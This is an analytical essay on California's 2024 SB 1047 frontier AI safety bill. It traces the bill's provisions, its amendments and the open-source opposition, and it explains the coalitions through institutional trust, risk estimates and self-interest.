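# California's SB 1047: How Trust in Regulators, Companies and Open-Source Communities Shaped Its Coalitions

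## The bill as introduced, and three explanations of who took which side

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Kohler (2024) judged that no other state measure on AI had stirred as much controversy.

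The alliances on both sides were odd, because some of the bill's supporters and the heads of two companies opposing it had signed the same warning about AI. That warning was a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signers. Both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for their work on deep learning. It also lists the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. By September 2024 Hinton and Bengio were backing SB 1047, OpenAI and Google were fighting it, and Anthropic had given it measured support after asking for changes.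 A company's position is not necessarily its chief executive's private opinion.

Each side included people with no common view of AI. CalMatters (2024) counted Elon Musk among the supporters, alongside Bengio. By April, an ironworkers' council and several small AI safety groups had endorsed the bill. One of its official sponsors argued mainly about monopoly. OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that called the dangers described in it imaginary.

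### Models, compute and the route through Sacramento

An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. The total amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations, is called training compute. Wiener told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, although performance on any single task is harder to forecast. Compute therefore gave legislators something to measure before anyone had tested the finished model. The most capable general-purpose models of their time are called frontier models; the committee's examples were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

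Some companies keep their models' weights secret and sell access, while others publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and change a model whose weights are public. Such models are called open-weight or, often and more loosely, "open-source". A changed version is a derivative model, for instance one that has been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on new data. Developers cannot recall copies of the weights once they are public.

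SB 1047 began in the Senate, where policy and budget committees examine a bill before all 40 senators vote on it. The 80-member Assembly then repeats the process. If the Assembly changes the text, the Senate must approve the changes before the bill goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. A bill can be amended at many points in this process. The final version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists the dates of ten rounds of amendments, five in each house, between 20 March and 22 August.

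### Wiener and the sponsors

SB 1047 turned the outline of an earlier bill, SB 294, into a detailed bill. Senator Scott Wiener's office had described SB 294 the previous September in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Under that outline, AI laboratories would test their most advanced models, tell the state how they planned to respond to any risks they found, and face strong liability for foreseeable damage.

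In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes it and often helps to write it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the extinction statement, was concerned about catastrophic risk. Encode Justice spoke for young people. Economic Security California Action worked on corporate power, and told the Judiciary Committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to the computing power and large models that everyone else depended on. The sponsors had different concerns, and two of the three did not require a high estimate of the chance of extinction.

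In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Scott Wiener's office argued that the state should act because Congress was paralysed and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI might not last. It also argued that people will not widely adopt a new technology unless they trust it, and that a set of core safety duties would help developers earn that trust. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their systems internally and externally before release. Wiener presented SB 1047 as a way to put such promises into law.

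That argument can be used for or against the bill. If the companies were going to keep their promises, the law would burden them little but also add little, so its value depends on how much people doubt those promises.

### What the February text required

The original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, if it was likely to match such a model on the standard tests, or benchmarks, that developers use to compare systems, or if it fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability.

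The same text defined a "computing cluster" as a set of networked machines with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about eleven and a half days, though real training runs take longer because they never reach the theoretical maximum. Wiener put the largest models of early 2024 at around 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The February text had no test based on cost. Wiener's office estimated that a model above the threshold would cost more than $100 million to train, and legislators later wrote that figure into the definition.

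Anyone with the training records can check how many operations were used to train a model, but the bill left the choice of benchmarks to industry best practice and standard-setting organisations. The public would therefore have had to trust bodies that the bill did not name. The Judiciary Committee, which was friendly to the bill, asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected more fundamentally that size is a poor guide to danger, since a small model can be malicious and a large one responsible.

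The bill then defined the harms. A covered model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to cause one of the following, and if the harm would have been significantly more difficult to cause without such a model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in a way that would be criminal in a human;
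- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill called these harms "critical harms". A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The last item on the list is open-ended, so the Attorney General, California's chief law officer, and then the courts would have had to decide what was comparable. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, wanted the $500 million figure removed because developers could hardly estimate it in early tests.

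#### The safety determination

Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later modification. The developer could also make the determination if the new model would score lower, on every relevant benchmark, than a model already known to be safe in this sense. It then had to send the new state regulator a certificate explaining its reasons, under penalty of perjury.

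A developer that could not make the finding could still train the model, but it had to protect the weights against theft, including by sophisticated attackers such as foreign governments, be able to shut the model down, and follow official guidance and industry best practice. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that specified tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it had to test the model again. If it still could not make the finding, it had to put safeguards in place before release, and it could not release the model if the risk was still unreasonable. A senior executive had to certify compliance every year, and the developer had to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

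The Chamber of Commerce coalition read this as circular, because a developer needs to train a model to test it but could not train it until it had shown the model to be safe. The California Senate Judiciary Committee answered that the coalition had misread the text. A developer only had to determine *whether* it could make the safety finding, and the committee expected that most could not make it before training and would follow the protocol instead. The committee was right about the wording. But if most developers could not make the finding, the bill's main requirement was the protocol, which developers would write themselves.

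The public would first have had to trust the company's own staff, who would choose the tests, run them and write up the results. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the campaign's website, used the word "self-assessments". Third parties would audit only "as appropriate". The perjury clause was meant to discourage dishonesty, and the bill added that an unreasonable finding was no defence if another developer or a recognised testing body had already identified the danger. The Future of Life Institute thought this was not enough, telling the committee that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework" and asking for either mandatory independent audits or a regulator with the power to audit. The bill's supporters were therefore already divided over how far to trust the companies when the companies had barely joined the debate.

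#### The off switch

"Full shutdown" meant stopping a covered model and all its copies and derivative models, on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". For a company that does not release its model weights, this duty is demanding but clear. The developer would write down in advance when it would carry out a shutdown. The public would rely on the developer to do so, and a court could order the shutdown if it did not.

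The wording of the shutdown definition was a serious problem for open-weight models. It referred to a "person" rather than the developer, and a company that has published its weights cannot switch off a stranger's copy. One could read the clause as covering only the company's own machines, or as making publication unlawful in practice. Another clause required developers to prevent people from building dangerous derivative models, which implies little confidence in what strangers do with published weights. Open-source developers organised against these provisions from May onwards, and the final text limited the shutdown to models that the developer controls.

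#### The regulator and the Attorney General

The certificates were to go to the Frontier Model Division, a new office inside California's Department of Technology. It would review the annual certifications and publish summaries, write safety standards, accredit outside bodies to certify compliance, and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. It would convene one committee on open-source AI and another to advise the governor on when AI might justify a state of emergency. It would also publish incident reports without naming the companies involved.

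This provision depended most on trust in government, because the division did not yet exist and had no record to judge. It would have needed staff who understood frontier models as well as the people building them did, and it would have covered its costs by charging fees, including one for each certificate a developer submitted. The Judiciary Committee wanted a stronger division with more resources. Industry associations preferred to wait for two federal bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, to finish their own guidelines. Both positions assume that some public body should set standards, but they differ on which one could do it well. Legislators removed the division from the bill in August.

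The bill as introduced required the Attorney General to sue when there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law. A court could order a developer to delete a model and its weights, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Civil penalties could reach 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. They required neither harm nor an imminent threat, so the state could have punished a company for poor precautions before anyone was harmed. Whether that power seems prudent or threatening depends largely on how one expects a prosecutor to use it. KQED reported that the August amendments removed the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

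#### Cloud companies, employees and a public computer

The bill also required companies that rent out computing power to keep records on any customer who bought enough of it to train a covered model. These records covered the customer's identity, means of payment, purpose and internet addresses. Banks carry out similar checks on their clients. The provider had to keep the records for seven years, hand them over on request and be able to shut down the customer's work in an emergency. This was awkward because the largest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, were also competitors or investors in AI, so the bill made them monitor their rivals. A separate clause required cloud providers and developers of covered models to publish uniform prices, which suggests that Wiener and the sponsors did not expect them to deal fairly unless the law required it.

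The whistleblower clause rested on distrust of management and confidence in staff. A developer could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General about violations, or punish them for it. The clause gained weight in June 2024, when current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", arguing that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that their internal governance could not be relied on to correct this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the letter at the top of its analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

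Finally, the bill provided for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups, which would be built only if the legislature later funded it. The public would have had to trust the state to run a large technical project, and universities and startups to use it well. Even Chamber of Progress liked this part. The Future of Life Institute saw a danger in it because the bill allowed private donations. The likely donors were the companies that the rest of the bill regulated, and dependence on them could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

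### The Senate vote in May

Hardly any senators objected to the bill in the spring. The Judiciary Committee's April list of supporters included about forty organisations, many of them AI safety groups or small technology firms. The nine registered opponents were all business and trade associations. They included no open-source groups, and no AI developer was listed under its own name. On 16 May a Senate committee approved the bill by 5 votes to 0, and its two Republican members did not vote, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). The full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. The sponsor Economic Security California Action (2024) welcomed a step towards technology that would serve more than "the interests and profits of a few powerful tech companies".

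Nine senators voted against the bill when the Senate voted again in August. By then, amendments had removed its new regulator, its perjury clause and much of the state's power to act before harm occurred. Opposition had grown while the state's role shrank, which would be surprising if senators were reacting only to the bill's text.

### Risk, trust and interest

There are three main ways to explain who took which side.

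The first explanation is that supporters thought AI was fairly likely to cause a catastrophe and opponents did not. If so, the two camps should give clearly different estimates of the danger, people should change sides when their estimates change, and an amendment that moves power from one office to another should win over almost nobody. Some of the record fits this explanation. Chamber of Progress accused the bill of forcing developers into "speculative fiction", and the Judiciary Committee replied by quoting the extinction statement, as though the danger were the point in dispute. The list of people who signed that statement and the companies they led fits badly.

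The second explanation is institutional trust, meaning whether people expected regulators, companies and open-source developers to be competent and to act in the public interest. It predicts that people with similar fears will split, depending on whether they think a state office can reduce the danger and whether they think companies will manage it on their own. It also predicts that objections will focus on who decides, and that amendments changing who decides will change people's positions. Shared distrust of the same companies also explains how a group worried about extinction and a group worried about monopoly could sponsor one bill. Kohler identified three questions on which the sides disagreed: whether frontier models may pose catastrophic risk, whether the federal government would act in time, and whether regulating misuse would work better. Only the first is an estimate of risk, since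 the second is about an institution. The third is partly technical, but it also depends on whether one would rather rely on developers to prevent harm or on the police and courts to deal with those who cause it.

The third explanation is self-interest. It predicts that people who would pay for the law will oppose it, people who would gain will support it, and companies will soften their opposition as compliance gets cheaper. The opposition of Google, Meta and OpenAI fits this well, but the theory can predict either side. Chamber of Progress argued that SB 1047 would entrench the largest developers by burdening newcomers. If that was right, the largest developers had a reason to want the bill, yet most of them fought it. Anthropic, which the law would also have covered, ended up giving it measured support. The theory explains little because one can always find an interest that fits the outcome,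 such as the financial value of a reputation for safety.

A simple inequality shows how the three fit together. It is an illustration only; nobody in Sacramento is known to have reasoned this way, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a person supports the law when

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance of a catastrophe without the law, q is the share of that risk which the law would remove, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the law. Let L be 1,000 and C be 5, in the same units.

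| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Share of risk removed (q) | Expected benefit (p × q × L) | Position when C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 10 | Support |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.5 | Oppose |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 6 | Support |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | Oppose |

The people in the first two rows have the same estimate of the danger but take opposite sides. The person in the third row thinks a catastrophe is one-fifth as likely as the person in the second row does, but still supports the law. In the last row, trust makes no difference because p is below C/L, here 0.005, so even a law that removed all of the risk would not be worth its cost. When p is above that level, whether someone supports the law can depend on q.

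Trust mainly affects q. Someone who expects the Frontier Model Division to hire able people and spot a bad safety protocol will give the law a high q. If they instead expect a slow office that approves whatever it receives, they will give it a low q and may also raise C to account for the damage a bad regulator could do. Trust in companies works in the opposite direction, because the statute adds little if OpenAI and Google will test their models carefully without it.

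Because p is the chance of catastrophe *without the law*, it already includes the effect of whatever companies would do voluntarily. An opponent of SB 1047 who gives a low p may believe that the models are not very dangerous, or that they are dangerous but their makers have the danger under control. The estimate alone is not enough to tell which, and the difference matters for interpreting the evidence because the second belief is a form of trust in the companies.

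A self-interested actor counts only its own losses and costs. If the person in the first row were a company that would bear the whole cost of the law but only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, L would fall to 100 and the benefit would fall from 10 to 1. The company would then oppose the law, even though it might privately agree that the law is good for the public.

Amendments help separate the explanations. Removing a state office can change q and C, but it does not make the models safer. If a critic comes to support the bill after such a change, the original objection cannot have rested only on a low estimate of the danger. Trust is harder to separate from interest, because the same amendment often made the bill both cheaper to comply with and less dependent on state officials. More useful evidence for that distinction comes from people who stood to gain or lose little from the bill,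 and from those who took a side against their own financial interest.

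## May to August 2024: open-source developers and startups organise against the bill

From late April 2024, programmers, startup founders, investors and academics argued that SB 1047 would end the release of powerful open models without explicitly banning it. The bill gave companies the same duties whether they published their models' weights or kept them secret, and the critics said nobody who published weights could carry out those duties. A company that keeps its weights secret can monitor how customers use the model, block those who misuse it, repair a safeguard that fails and, in an emergency, switch the model off, but a company that publishes its weights can do none of this to the copies that other people download.

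### Why the same duties weighed more on open models

Critics focused on the original bill's requirements that developers be able to shut down a model and all its copies, and that they prevent dangerous derivative models. Legislators could fix the shutdown requirement by limiting it to machines the developer controls. The derivatives requirement was harder to fix because part of the danger lies in what other people do with their copies, and modifying a copy is inexpensive.

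Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of the answers steer the model. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team and now runs an AI investment fund, discussed this method in his newsletter. In *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone* (2024), he wrote that there is no known way to stop someone from fine-tuning an open model until the refusals are gone. He added that closed models fail too, because users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get past the safeguards. But a company with a closed model can respond to a jailbreak once it learns of it.

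In June, the bill made the original developer answer for a model's safety until someone retrained it with nearly a third of the original computing power. "It is not clear that this is possible," wrote the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which supported the bill. The committee pointed out that a model's behaviour can change with very little retraining. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. OpenAI's own guidance was that behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data.

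Changing a model's behaviour does not give it a new ability to design a weapon, but a small change may be all an attacker needs if the model already contains the knowledge and only refuses to share it.

### What the opponents wrote

Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI laboratory Answer.AI, sent Wiener a detailed objection on 29 April. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) made most of the arguments that others repeated over the summer. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta had launched to promote open AI, opposed an early version of the bill in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. Free-market organisations and individuals then signed the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*.

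On 21 June the investment firm Y Combinator, an early backer of Airbnb and DoorDash, published a letter objecting to the bill, signed by about 140 AI startups or their founders. Wiener represented the district where the firm is based, according to Politico's report, *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Three more objections followed within a week in August, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), from the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and from Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024). Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group, and Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models.

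#### Openness as a safety measure

Howard's most distinctive claim was that the bill would make AI less safe. He argued that when weights are public, more experts can look for faults, and society does not depend on a few companies that could all fail. The AI Alliance made the same argument from the history of open-source software and cited a joint statement with more than 1,200 signers. The R Street coalition mentioned interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model and has relied heavily on open weights.

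The research argument is strong, since nobody can examine a model's internals through a chat window. The comparison with software is weaker. When someone finds a bug in an open-source program, the maintainers publish a repair that most users want, but if an open model is found to help with making a weapon, the people who want that help will keep the old copy. Bengio stressed this irreversibility. In a reply to Li that Kohler quoted, he argued that prohibiting "illegal activity" in the terms of service was a box-checking exercise and not a remedy.

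Howard's claim also depends on trust, because it holds only if the strangers who download a model find and report more faults than they exploit. Wiener had reason to hope they would too, but his bill made the original developer plan for the possibility that they wouldn't.

#### Help for the largest companies

Almost all of the opponents argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies. In the simplest version of this argument, Andreessen Horowitz said that big technology firms employ "armies of lawyers", while a startup must hire expensive outside counsel. Wiener answered that nobody who spends less than $100 million on training a model would need the lawyers. The firm replied that many AI startups had raised well over $100 million from investors. This was a poor reply, because a company can raise that much without spending it all on the computing power for one model.

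Li made a better argument in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024). Universities and small companies download the largest models rather than train them. If legal risk persuades the few companies that can afford such training to stop publishing weights, students lose the models they study, and startups have to buy access from the companies they hoped to compete with. The AI Alliance made the same point about small firms. Exempting small developers doesn't answer this argument, because the harm to them would come from the large companies' decision to stop publishing weights.

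The R Street coalition predicted nearly the opposite effect on competition, with the bill putting the leading companies at a disadvantage. It argued that the first company to cross the $100 million threshold would face permanent regulation. Because computing costs fall fast, a rival could train an equally large model six months later for less and face no regulation.

#### Distrust of the people who would apply the law

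Opponents expected several officials to misuse the law. The R Street coalition feared that the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state regulator, would search companies' finances to check that they were not secretly training covered models. The signers of Y Combinator's letter wrote that vague terms would let judges "interpret however they like", as quoted in ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. In an interview for Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024), Daniel Jeffries, head of the startup Kentaurus AI, objected to a "small unelected board" that could set standards on a whim.

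Ng developed this objection furthest. In a second newsletter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), he called the division's five-person board a good target for lobbyists who wanted to raise costs for open-source teams. He also imagined an aggressive prosecutor persuading a jury, years after a release, that safeguards that once seemed sensible were never "reasonable". His argument combines distrust of officials with distrust of the closed-model companies that might influence them.

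Andreessen Horowitz was wrong to complain that the division would face "no requirements or guardrails" if it changed the computing thresholds from 2027 onwards. The Assembly committee's version required the thresholds to follow scientific evidence and accepted international standards, and left the $100 million figure to the legislature. Ng had better grounds for a similar worry, because the threshold for fine-tuning had no minimum cost at the time. The division could have lowered it until small teams working on covered models fell under the law.

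Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face were much less hostile. They called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation", welcomed the public computing cluster, and asked for clear rules on how the regulator should update its thresholds. Howard wanted the state to invest in expertise at its agencies. These critics thought the proposed regulator was badly designed or lacked expertise, but they did not reject the idea of one.

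#### Few claims that the danger was small

Ng was the only one of these opponents to dismiss the danger plainly, and in TIME he called warnings of "hypothetical harms" irresponsible. Li objected to the bill's priorities, complaining that it ignored bias and deepfakes. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill's benefits were close to nil because building bioweapons and attacking computer networks are already crimes. In the previous section's inequality, that is a low estimate of q, the share of the risk that the law would remove. It has little bearing on p, the chance of catastrophe. The argument is also weak, because a prosecution after a mass-casualty attack comes too late to protect the victims.

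| Opponent | Catastrophe is unlikely | Officials or courts would judge badly | Large companies would gain | Openness makes AI safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | Only that many open models pose minimal risk | Mildly; agencies need expertise | Yes | Yes |
| AI Alliance | Not argued | Not argued | Indirectly, if small firms lose open models | Yes |
| R Street Institute | Not argued | Yes | No; the first company over the line loses | Yes |
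| Y Combinator, in ITPro | Not argued | Yes, of judges | Yes | Not among its main concerns |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No; existing law covers the harms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Li | No; the bill neglects other harms | Not argued | Yes | No; openness serves research and teaching |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face | Hinted at | Partly; thresholds need clear rules | Small firms would suffer | Yes |
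| Ng | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first column has the fewest entries, which is some evidence for the trust explanation, but people write public letters to persuade. A lobbyist who privately thinks the danger is imaginary may choose to tell a worried legislator that the regulator is badly designed.

#### Responsibility for other people's misuse

Many of the opponents also argued that an AI model is a general-purpose tool and that its maker should not be held responsible for what users do with it. This argument does not depend on trust. Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and argued that motor makers would stop making useful motors if they were liable for bombs. Howard and the Mozilla group used word processors as their example. Y Combinator's founders wrote that developers "often cannot predict all possible applications",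 as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who supported the bill, replied to Li in *Dear Fei-Fei* that it asked developers for reasonable safeguards against a short list of extreme harms, not for predictions of every use. The motor comparison also overlooks that the February text counted only harms that would have been significantly harder to cause without a covered model, whereas a motor is an easily replaced part of a bomb. The comparison works better against the derivatives duty, because a developer can test for a listed danger but cannot supervise what someone does with the weights afterwards.

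### Wiener's replies and the amendments

On 20 May, Wiener answered the first wave of criticism in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024). He wrote that the shutdown duty had always ended when a developer released the weights. He may have intended this, but the bill's February wording did not make it clear. He also offered to change the definitions of covered and derivative models, and listed harsher ideas he had rejected, including state licences and lawsuits by members of the public.

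Wiener's second reply, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (1 July 2024), was angrier. Y Combinator's founders had written that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener called this a scare tactic, since perjury means knowingly lying under oath. He pointed out that injured people could already sue AI developers under ordinary negligence law, and complained that neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had sent him a detailed proposal.

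Wiener was right about perjury. Andreessen Horowitz conceded in August that the offence requires wilfulness, and argued instead that executives could not safely swear to a forecast of what a model might do. The firm made a clearer error, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely in *Lies and deception*, when it told people that developers must prove a model "can't possibly" be used for the listed harms. The bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. But Wiener also made his bill sound milder than it was when he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. The June text also allowed court orders against an imminent threat.

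#### The shutdown duty

The legislature rewrote the shutdown duty more than once. In early June it limited the duty to machines held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed these changes clause by clause in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* and noted that the duty to report safety incidents also no longer extended beyond the developer's control. The Assembly committee then told open-source developers they could "rest easy", because the models they downloaded would contain no kill switch.

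The committee's own wording was less reassuring. It defined a full shutdown as stopping "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the words about control applied only to derivatives. The bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the control limit also covered downloaded copies, but a reader had to combine two definitions to see this. The final version, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, applied "controlled by a developer" to both covered models and their derivatives.

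Li's article appeared two months after the June change, but she still wrote that programmers would fear the deletion of models they had downloaded. By then the original developer had no duty to shut down copies on other people's computers. The one remaining possibility was that a cloud company would cut off someone running an open model. Cloud companies had to be able to do this to any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, but few students or startups rent that much.

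#### The derivative-model rule

The February text treated a modified model as a derivative of the original, however extensive the changes. A company that published weights could therefore have been responsible for a model that another company had largely rebuilt. The early June amendments ended that responsibility once someone fine-tuned the model with more than 25 per cent of the original computing power. Later that month the Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and in August the legislature added a minimum fine-tuning cost of $10 million.

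Under the final text, someone who fine-tunes a covered model becomes the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning passes both thresholds. Suppose a company spends $120 million on computing power to train a covered model and publishes the weights. One startup spends $4 million retraining it, and another spends $12 million. The result depends on the price of computing. Mowshowitz cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024. The last row assumes that the price later halves.

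| Startup's spending | Price of 10^26 operations | Operations bought | Responsible for the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $70 million | 5.7 × 10^24 | Original company |
| $12 million | $70 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | Original company |
| $12 million | $35 million | 3.4 × 10^25 | Startup |

The startup that spends $4 million never becomes responsible under SB 1047, however cheap computing gets, because it stays below the $10 million minimum. It doesn't have to write a safety protocol or hire an auditor. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that people who spend less than $10 million on fine-tuning count as non-developers and have no obligations. The startup that spends $12 million is also exempt at 2024 prices, because reaching the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $21 million. If the price of 10^26 operations falls below $40 million,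 that startup meets both the spending and computing thresholds and takes on the full set of duties.

The final text has a gap here that looks like a drafting mistake. Its definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy below the operations threshold only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the $4 million model is neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, like most accounts of the bill, treats cheap fine-tunes as the original developer's responsibility. The original company might have used the gap in its defence, but the Attorney General could have replied that the covered model itself had "materially enabled" the harm.

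To hold the original company liable for a terrorist attack that used the $4 million model, the Attorney General would have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. For a model that cost $120 million in computing power, the penalty for a first violation could reach $12 million, and damages had no such limit. The company could not have used a licence to shift liability to downloaders, because the bill voided such contract terms.

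### Whether the amendments met the objection

The AI Alliance had asked for three changes to the bill. It wanted a workable version of the exemption for models that a developer could show to be safe, duties that ended where the developer's control ended, and exceptions for open-source developers who took suitable precautions.

The legislature removed the exemption instead of repairing it, though the higher cost threshold took many of the developers who might have needed it out of the bill's scope. It gave open-source developers no exception but reserved a seat for them on the new board. The final text limited the requirements for shutdown, protection against theft and incident reporting to copies that the developer controls. It put no such limit on the duty to take reasonable care that derivatives do not cause critical harm, or on the ban on releasing a model when the risk from its derivatives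 was unreasonable.

Open-source developers' main objection therefore still applied. A closed developer could meet the duty of care partly by monitoring its customers, while an open developer had to take all its precautions before release, knowing that others could remove its safeguards. In judging reasonable care, a court could also compare a developer's precautions with those of companies that had comparably powerful models. If most of those companies kept their weights secret, an open developer might have looked careless, although no court ever got to rule on this.

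Better drafting could not have removed this disagreement. Mowshowitz argued that if any retraining ended the original developer's responsibility, open models would in effect be unregulated, because anyone can undo their safeguards. He already considered the shutdown exception too generous, because it excused open developers from a safety measure on the grounds that they could not perform it. The campaign's website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, stated that companies could publish any covered model after suitable safety tests. Both sides could accept that description, but they disagreed about what should happen when a model fails the tests and who should decide that it has failed.

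### Why the opposition persisted

Ng acknowledged in TIME that the legislature had made the bill "less bad" by removing the perjury clause and adding the cost thresholds, but he still wanted a veto. In *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, an interview published by Stanford Law School, Mark Lemley, a law professor there, also said the changes had reduced the harm to open source but that compliance would remain a significant burden.

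Ng's position is easier to understand as distrust than as a low estimate of risk. Wiener had written in May that frontier models might never develop the dangerous abilities, in which case developers would have little to do beyond testing. Someone confident that the models are harmless should expect them to pass the tests, and should see the bill mostly as paperwork. That person would see it as a disaster for open source only if they also expected large compliance costs, or expected auditors, prosecutors and juries to find danger where there is none, and Ng expected both.

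Mozilla's position is more telling, because Mozilla wanted regulation and the legislature changed several provisions it had criticised. Mozilla had asked for a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance", but the legislature replaced that standard with "reasonable care". It had also asked for a broader definition of open-source AI and firmer rules for the Frontier Model Division, but the legislature removed both the definition and the division. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), issued after the bill passed, thanked Wiener for the improvements but still opposed the bill. It objected, for example, that the new Board of Frontier Models would oversee the computing thresholds without any duty to update them "as AI proves safe".

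The final text mostly addressed that example. It required the agency to set new thresholds every year, aimed at models that pose significant risk, with advice from the open-source community. Board members could have no financial interest in companies they regulated, which also addressed part of Ng's fear of capture. The agency could not change the $100 million and $10 million minimums, so it could not have extended the developer duties to small teams. But the text did not oblige the agency to raise a threshold when models turned out to be harmless. That omission would have seemed important to people who expected regulators to hold on to their powers, but minor to those who expected them to follow the evidence.

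Remaining legal exposure is a separate and sound reason for concern. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote that open developers would take on "indefinite liability" for hostile retraining and depend on "the mercy of regulators". Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* collected his remark with those of other opponents. Once the bill required that a developer's own failure must have caused the harm, "indefinite liability" was an exaggeration. Yet a published model can circulate for decades and its developer can never withdraw it, so a cautious company lawyer could advise against publication without particularly distrusting California's officials.

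Investors also had an obvious interest. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI development firms and that it was a leading investor in open-source developers. Ng's AI Fund invests in startups. Li's startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024), and Lovely reported in *With Newsom's veto, Big Tech beats democracy* that Andreessen Horowitz was among its backers. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety was behind one of the bill's sponsors, told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content".

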